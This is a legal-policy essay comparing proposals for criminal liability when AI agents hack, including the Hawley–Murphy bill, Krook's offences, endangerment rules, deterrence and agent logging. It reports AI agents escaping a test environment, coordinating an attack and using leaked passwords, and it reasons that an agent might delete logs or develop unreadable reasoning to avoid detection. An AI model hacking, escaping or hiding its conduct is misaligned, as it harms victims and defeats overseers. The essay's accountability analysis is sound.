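On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and expose both groups to criminal and civil liability, as reported in the fullest account, a Taiwanese news article titled *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

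According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley wants AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill's term "operator" therefore seems broad enough to cover both an ordinary person who gives an AI agent a task and a company that runs AI agents for its customers.

The mental state required of operators is less clear. In 葉's summary, operators are liable if they know that their AI agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This is stricter than Hawley's phrase "reckless deployment", because a person can be reckless about something they only suspect. Calling an AI agent reckless is also odd, since recklessness is a mental state. Courts could make better sense of the rule by asking whether the operator disregarded a risk that the AI agent would hack somebody. The choice between knowledge and recklessness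 matters in version B of the price-list example, where the user demands a rival's prices by any means. A user who saw that the coding agent might break in, and did not care, would be guilty if recklessness is enough but not if the prosecution must prove knowledge.

Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their AI agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Almost any developer of a good coding agent would meet the first condition, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. This is a negligence standard, and it could have changed the Hugging Face case. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, because it was testing how well they did it. Prosecutors would have had to show only that the test environment was not reasonably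 secure, and the warnings of June and early July would have helped them.

The current Act lets victims of hacking sue but expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which is nearly the opposite of the bill's approach to careless developers. Congress would have to narrow that exclusion for victims to benefit from the bill.

Murphy said that company executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. If the Act's existing penalties applied, a first offence committed for commercial advantage could carry up to five years in prison. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. States normally enforce federal statutes through civil suits, so presumably only the Justice Department would bring criminal charges.

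Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had. A day later, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) described only plans to introduce it. Even if Congress passes the bill, nobody could face charges under it for the Hugging Face breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

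### Objections in Washington

Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents the day before the announcement. Most of the other Republicans there worried about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind. The worry has some basis, because American developers would pay for the safeguards while a Chinese developer beyond the reach of American courts might not, and users who want a less restricted model could switch to a foreign one. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and got dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the bill's duty is limited to preventing hacking, and it isn't clear that an American company would be more competitive if its AI agents broke into its customers' servers.

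The White House prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best way to guarantee safety is to make "the creators" "liable for what they build and generate". This reasoning favors Hawley's bill unless current law already makes the creators liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may be too pessimistic about civil claims. Paul Ohm told the hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already make AI companies liable in civil court. These civil laws would not fill a gap in criminal law.

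Leonard Bailey's objection, that hacking law should not single out a technology, is easier to meet. Congress could make it an offence to negligently cause unauthorised access through any program. This would cover both an escaped AI agent and a computer worm that escaped from a careless laboratory. Courts would also not have to decide which programs are AI agents.

The bill is hardest on developers who publish their models or software for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards, so a court might find that no safeguard was reasonable and that the developer should not have published at all. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers not to ban downloadable models, which they consider useful for defence. Cairn's developer, whose free platform the October hacker used, might also be at risk. Congress could reduce this problem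 by having courts judge safeguards as they stood at publication and excuse a developer whose safeguards somebody else deliberately removed.

Some reformers would focus more on compensating victims. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack, and making developers and deployers strictly liable when such an attack kills or seriously injures someone. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Strict liability is easier to justify for compensation than for punishment, because someone has to bear the loss, the victim did not choose to run the AI agent, and a civil judgment doesn't mark anyone as a criminal.

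### Krook's strict liability for known risks

Krook proposes bringing strict liability into criminal law. Users of AI agents, and workers the agents hire, would be liable for commonly known risks even if they were unaware of them, so they would no longer benefit from staying ignorant. This would also help prosecutors when an AI agent splits a crime into harmless-looking tasks and each worker says they suspected nothing.

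In version C, where the user asks for prices on a public website and the AI agent logs in with a leaked password, the user could be guilty if the public generally knows that AI agents sometimes get past login pages that way. It is hard to say when a risk becomes commonly known. In May 2026, most people had probably never heard of such behaviour, but after that autumn's headlines a prosecutor could argue that most had. A user's guilt should not depend on how closely the public follows news about AI agents.

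If a risk is commonly known, a reasonable person knows about it, so a negligence offence would already cover users who ignored it. Strict liability would add only convictions of people who took proper care. In *Callow v Tillstone* (1900), a butcher was guilty of putting unsound meat on sale even though he had first had a vet examine the carcass, and the vet had wrongly passed it as sound. A user who told an AI agent to use only public sources and checked its work every hour could be convicted in the same way. The worker who buys a backpack for a stranger has even less chance of avoiding guilt, because they cannot see the rest of the plan.

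Legislatures could add a defence for people who took reasonable precautions, as some regulatory statutes do. The proposal would then amount to a negligence offence in which the accused must prove that they were careful. That might suit a company that runs thousands of AI agents and keeps records, but a pensioner with one agent and no records would struggle to prove that they took care.

### An offence of bypassing safeguards

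Krook's other proposal, an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, fits criminal law better because it depends on a deliberate act by the user. It would also help where the main crime is hard to charge. In Germany, for example, a user who tricks a coding agent into attacking a server may escape conviction for data espionage if the agent cannot get in. A bypass offence would still apply because it would be complete before the attack began.

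But many people bypass safeguards for good reasons. *AgentHarm* did so in its tests, and companies pay security testers to do similar work. American copyright law has had the same problem with digital locks. It prohibits breaking them but makes exceptions for some security research.

The offence would also need a definition of a safeguard. Models sometimes refuse lawful requests, and a nurse who gets an answer about overdoses by rewording her question has knowingly got past a refusal. She should not have to prove that she is a researcher. The simplest solution would be to require that the accused bypassed the safeguard to commit or help with another crime. A user in version A who pretends to own the rival's server would still be guilty, but a user in version C would not, because that user never bypassed anything.

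### Endangerment offences and permissible risk

Sachoulidou discusses filling the gap by punishing people for creating a danger instead of waiting for harm. Drunk driving is an example. The driver is guilty even if the road was empty, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove that alcohol caused an accident. A similar offence could punish an operator who gives an untested AI agent access to other people's systems. It would avoid much of the dispute about causation, and the prosecution wouldn't have to prove that the operator intended a particular break-in.

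Britain already has a broad offence of this kind for physical danger. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect the public from risks to health and safety arising from its business, as far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case, the Court of Appeal upheld the Science Museum's conviction because bacteria in its cooling system had exposed people outside to a risk of legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. A hospital that let an untested AI agent control its drug pumps could be guilty under the same rule before any patient was harmed. The Act doesn't cover risks to data, such as a company's price list, so a legislature would have to decide whether endangering data deserves similar treatment.

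The main argument against such offences is the doctrine of permissible risk, which Sachoulidou raises. The law accepts that useful activities remain somewhat dangerous even when people take proper care. People die in car crashes every year, but a careful driver in a roadworthy car has done nothing wrong. If society wants people to use AI agents, it must accept some risk from them too. An endangerment offence that ignored this would punish people for using a lawful product, even though most of them would never harm anyone.

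The two can coexist if the offence is tied to specific precautions. For example, a legislature might require operators to test an AI agent before giving it administrator access, and punish those who knowingly skip the test, so that operators know what to do. But specific rules go out of date quickly, and a test written for the AI agents of 2026 may not cover what agents can do in 2028. A vague duty to run AI agents "safely" would last longer, but people would have to guess what it required.

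Such an offence could have applied to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July 2026. The question would have been whether the company had met the required standard of isolation, and the prosecution would not have had to prove that anyone expected the agents to reach Hugging Face. If the agents had escaped even though the company had met the standard, its managers would have had a good defence, and the law should probably allow them one.

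### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose factors that would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. Courts could then describe an AI agent's conduct in terms many statutes already use. In version C, the agent's log might show that it recognised that a page was for customers only, looked for a password and used it to get in. It would be strange to call that sequence accidental, even if the agent has no mind in the human sense.

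The idea would help with rules that distinguish accidental from deliberate events, such as an insurance policy that covers only one of them. It would also give meaning to a statute that refers to an AI agent acting "recklessly", as the Hawley–Murphy bill may do.

Even if the law recognised an AI agent's intention, there would still be nobody to convict in version C. The agent itself cannot be convicted, and the user did not share its aim of getting past the login page. A legislature would also have to attribute the agent's intention to somebody, as American law attributes an employee's crime to a company. Such a rule is at least conceivable for companies. Under it, OpenAI could have been guilty of intentionally accessing Hugging Face, because its agents intended to do so. But the company would then be convicted of an intentional crime that no human in it had intended. An offence of negligence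 would describe what went wrong more accurately. Attributing the agent's intention to an individual user would be worse, since that person could go to prison for a decision they neither made nor knew about.

### Deterring the AI agent

In *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor propose that the law should try to deter the AI agent itself instead of looking for somebody to blame. Their example is an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The agent cannot deserve punishment, but if it chooses actions by comparing their expected profits and costs, a large enough penalty will make manipulation unattractive. Economists have long used a simplified model of human criminals who reason this way, and Nerantzi and Sartor argue that it may fit machines better than people. They want this system of deterrence to be separate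 from criminal law.

The argument is persuasive for a trading program with a measurable goal and an account from which a penalty can be deducted. Most AI agents that book travel or write code have neither. They run on language models, and it is uncertain how much a possible fine would influence them. An explicit prohibition in the instructions worked best in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, and it needs no system of penalties.

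Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a break-in is worth 10 units to an AI agent, the penalty is 60, and the agent expects to be caught one time in five. The expected penalty is 60 × 0.2 = 12, so the break-in isn't worthwhile. If the agent can halve the chance of detection by deleting its logs, the expected penalty falls to 6, and its best option is to break in and delete them. An AI agent that responds perfectly to penalties therefore has a reason to hide its conduct, and hiding it would also make evidence against human offenders harder to find. Designers would have to make the penalty for deleting logs even larger, or put the logs where the agent cannot reach them.

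Someone, usually the owner, also has to pay the penalty. If the owner did nothing wrong, that resembles strict civil liability, though it may still be a sensible way to pay for harm.

### Punishing the AI system itself

Other writers would go further and convict the AI system. Hallevy's third model would make it directly liable, and the thesis reviewed by Spilgies would recognise advanced AI systems as "electronic persons". Mia Swart's *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes* (2023) explores liability beyond the individual human defendant. Convicting the system is most attractive when an autonomous weapon has killed civilians and no commander was at fault, because a verdict would at least officially record that the victims were wronged.

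Most writers reject the idea because punishment would do little to something that, as far as anyone knows, cannot suffer or feel guilt. It is also unclear what a court would punish. If one of 500 identical AI agents breaks into a server, deleting that copy leaves 499 with the same tendencies. Deleting the underlying model would remove a product that millions of people use lawfully. When an AI system is dangerous, its developer or a regulator can shut it down without a criminal trial, as OpenAI did with its research prototype.

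Supporters can fairly reply that companies don't feel guilt either. But a fine on a company costs its shareholders money, and they can replace the managers. An AI system has no shareholders and usually no assets. If a legislature let it own assets, a developer might put risky work in the name of an electronic person with a small bank balance and let it take the blame. Commanders could shift blame to weapons in the same way, which is a particularly serious objection to Swart's idea.

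International electronic liability would also be very difficult to adopt. The states that drafted the Rome Statute in 1998 could not agree even to let the International Criminal Court try companies. An amendment of this kind would take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states ratified it.

One of Abbott and Sarch's suggestions is that the law designate a responsible person for each AI system in advance. That person would have to supervise the system and could be punished for failing to do so. This would end some arguments about who was in charge, but it could encourage companies to appoint a junior employee with no authority to stop the system. The law should therefore require the designated person to have that authority.

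### Making AI agents traceable

Prosecutors can use a new offence only if they can identify whom to charge. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that show which AI agent is acting, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. When an agent contacts a website, the website would receive an identifying code that leads to the company running the agent, and that company would know which customer gave the agent its task.

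Senator Mark Warner has taken up part of this idea in the AI AGENT Act, which he formally introduced on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a registry of AI agent providers, run by the Federal Trade Commission, that would help to establish which human is behind an AI agent. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says the draft also sets out how individuals may delegate tasks to "custodial user agents". These delegation rules could affect disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity, because they bear on whether a customer may send an AI agent to a large platform.

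The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 3 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write security standards for AI agents within a year. The standards would cover continuous monitoring and logs that nobody can secretly alter. According to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026), they would also cover ways to identify AI agents and the people behind them, but would be voluntary for most organisations. Voluntary standards can still influence a court's view of reasonable care, but they won't get hackers to identify themselves.

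Criminals can avoid compulsory identifiers too. A user with a downloaded model can leave the identifier out, steal somebody else's or make the AI agent look like a person using a browser. Websites could refuse AI agents that have no identifier, which would stop less determined offenders but not attackers who bypass the website's access controls. Identifiers would be most useful against people who use commercial services under their own names, whom investigators can often find already.

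Laws requiring AI agents to be traceable to their users would also affect the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If website operators could see who had sent an AI agent, they could record that person's medical searches or political reading. Number plates avoid this problem because other drivers see only the number, while the police can look up the owner. AI companies could likewise withhold a customer's name until a court orders them to disclose it. This would protect innocent users better than a public registry of names, without making investigations much slower.

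Logs are useful even when investigators already have a suspect. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found more than 1,200 AI agents on the unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face case. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, but only about 700 of the agents carried out the attack. Without records, nobody could have identified which ones did. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, urged senators to require companies to preserve agents' written reasoning. He also warned, according to 葉, that within 12 months models might develop a language that humans cannot understand. Logs of reasoning might then no longer be useful evidence, though logs of actions still would be.

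Some reporting duties are already in force. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so most data theft does not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it will require automatic logs for high-risk systems. Under EU and British data-protection law, an organisation must usually report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. None of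 these duties requires a company to name the user behind an attack.

Stanciuc reports that on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". These demands are not law, but the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make some reports to the Department of Homeland Security compulsory. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, companies would also have to preserve forensic records, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Investigators could then rerun the model to test a claim that it acted on its own initiative.

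### The proposals compared

The first three situations in the table are versions A, B and C of the price-list example. In the fourth, nobody can identify the user.

| Proposal | Crime ordered | Result demanded by any means | Lawful task turns unlawful | Unidentified user | Whom it might punish unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | User is already guilty; could add a careless developer | User, if recklessness is enough | Developer with poor safeguards, seldom the user | Developer only | Publishers of downloadable models and security tools |
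| Krook's strict liability | Could add hired workers | User, if the risk is commonly known | User, if the risk is commonly known | Hired workers only | Careful users and unsuspecting workers |
| Krook's bypass offence | User who tricked the AI agent | Only a user who bypassed a safeguard | Nobody | Nobody | Researchers, and people whose lawful requests a model refused |
| Endangerment offences | Could add a careless operator | User or operator who skipped required precautions | The same | Operator only | People whose conduct harmed nobody |
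| Gervais and Nay's factors | Not needed | Company, if a statute attributes the intention to it | The same | Company, on the same condition | Companies for intentions no human had |
| Nerantzi and Sartor's deterrence | AI agent, if it responds to costs | The same | The same | The same | Blameless owners who pay the penalty |
| Punishing the AI system | AI system, alongside the user | AI system | AI system | AI system, while the user stays free | Owners and lawful users of the same model |
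| Identifiers and logs | Evidence of the order | Evidence of what the user knew | Evidence that may clear the user | May identify careless offenders | Nobody directly, but innocent users lose privacy |

Only Krook's strict liability would reliably convict the user in version C, and that is a reason to hesitate about it, because the user asked for something lawful. If the operator or developer could have prevented the break-in at reasonable cost, an offence aimed at them would do more good. If nobody could have prevented it, the rival needs compensation more than a conviction.

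The case for reform is stronger in version B. A user who realises that the coding agent may break in and goes ahead anyway has chosen to put the rival at risk. Germany can already punish that choice, but England and the United States generally cannot under their basic hacking offences. An offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access would close this gap without affecting a user who never saw the danger.

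Legislatures would also have to combine these laws carefully. If a company must report every escape of an AI agent and each report may lead to a prosecution for negligence, its staff have a reason not to look hard for escapes. To address a similar problem, American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly, though not for crimes or accidents. Legislatures could give AI companies similar protection for a first escape that they report at once, but should not extend it to a company that restarts the same test without fixing the fault.
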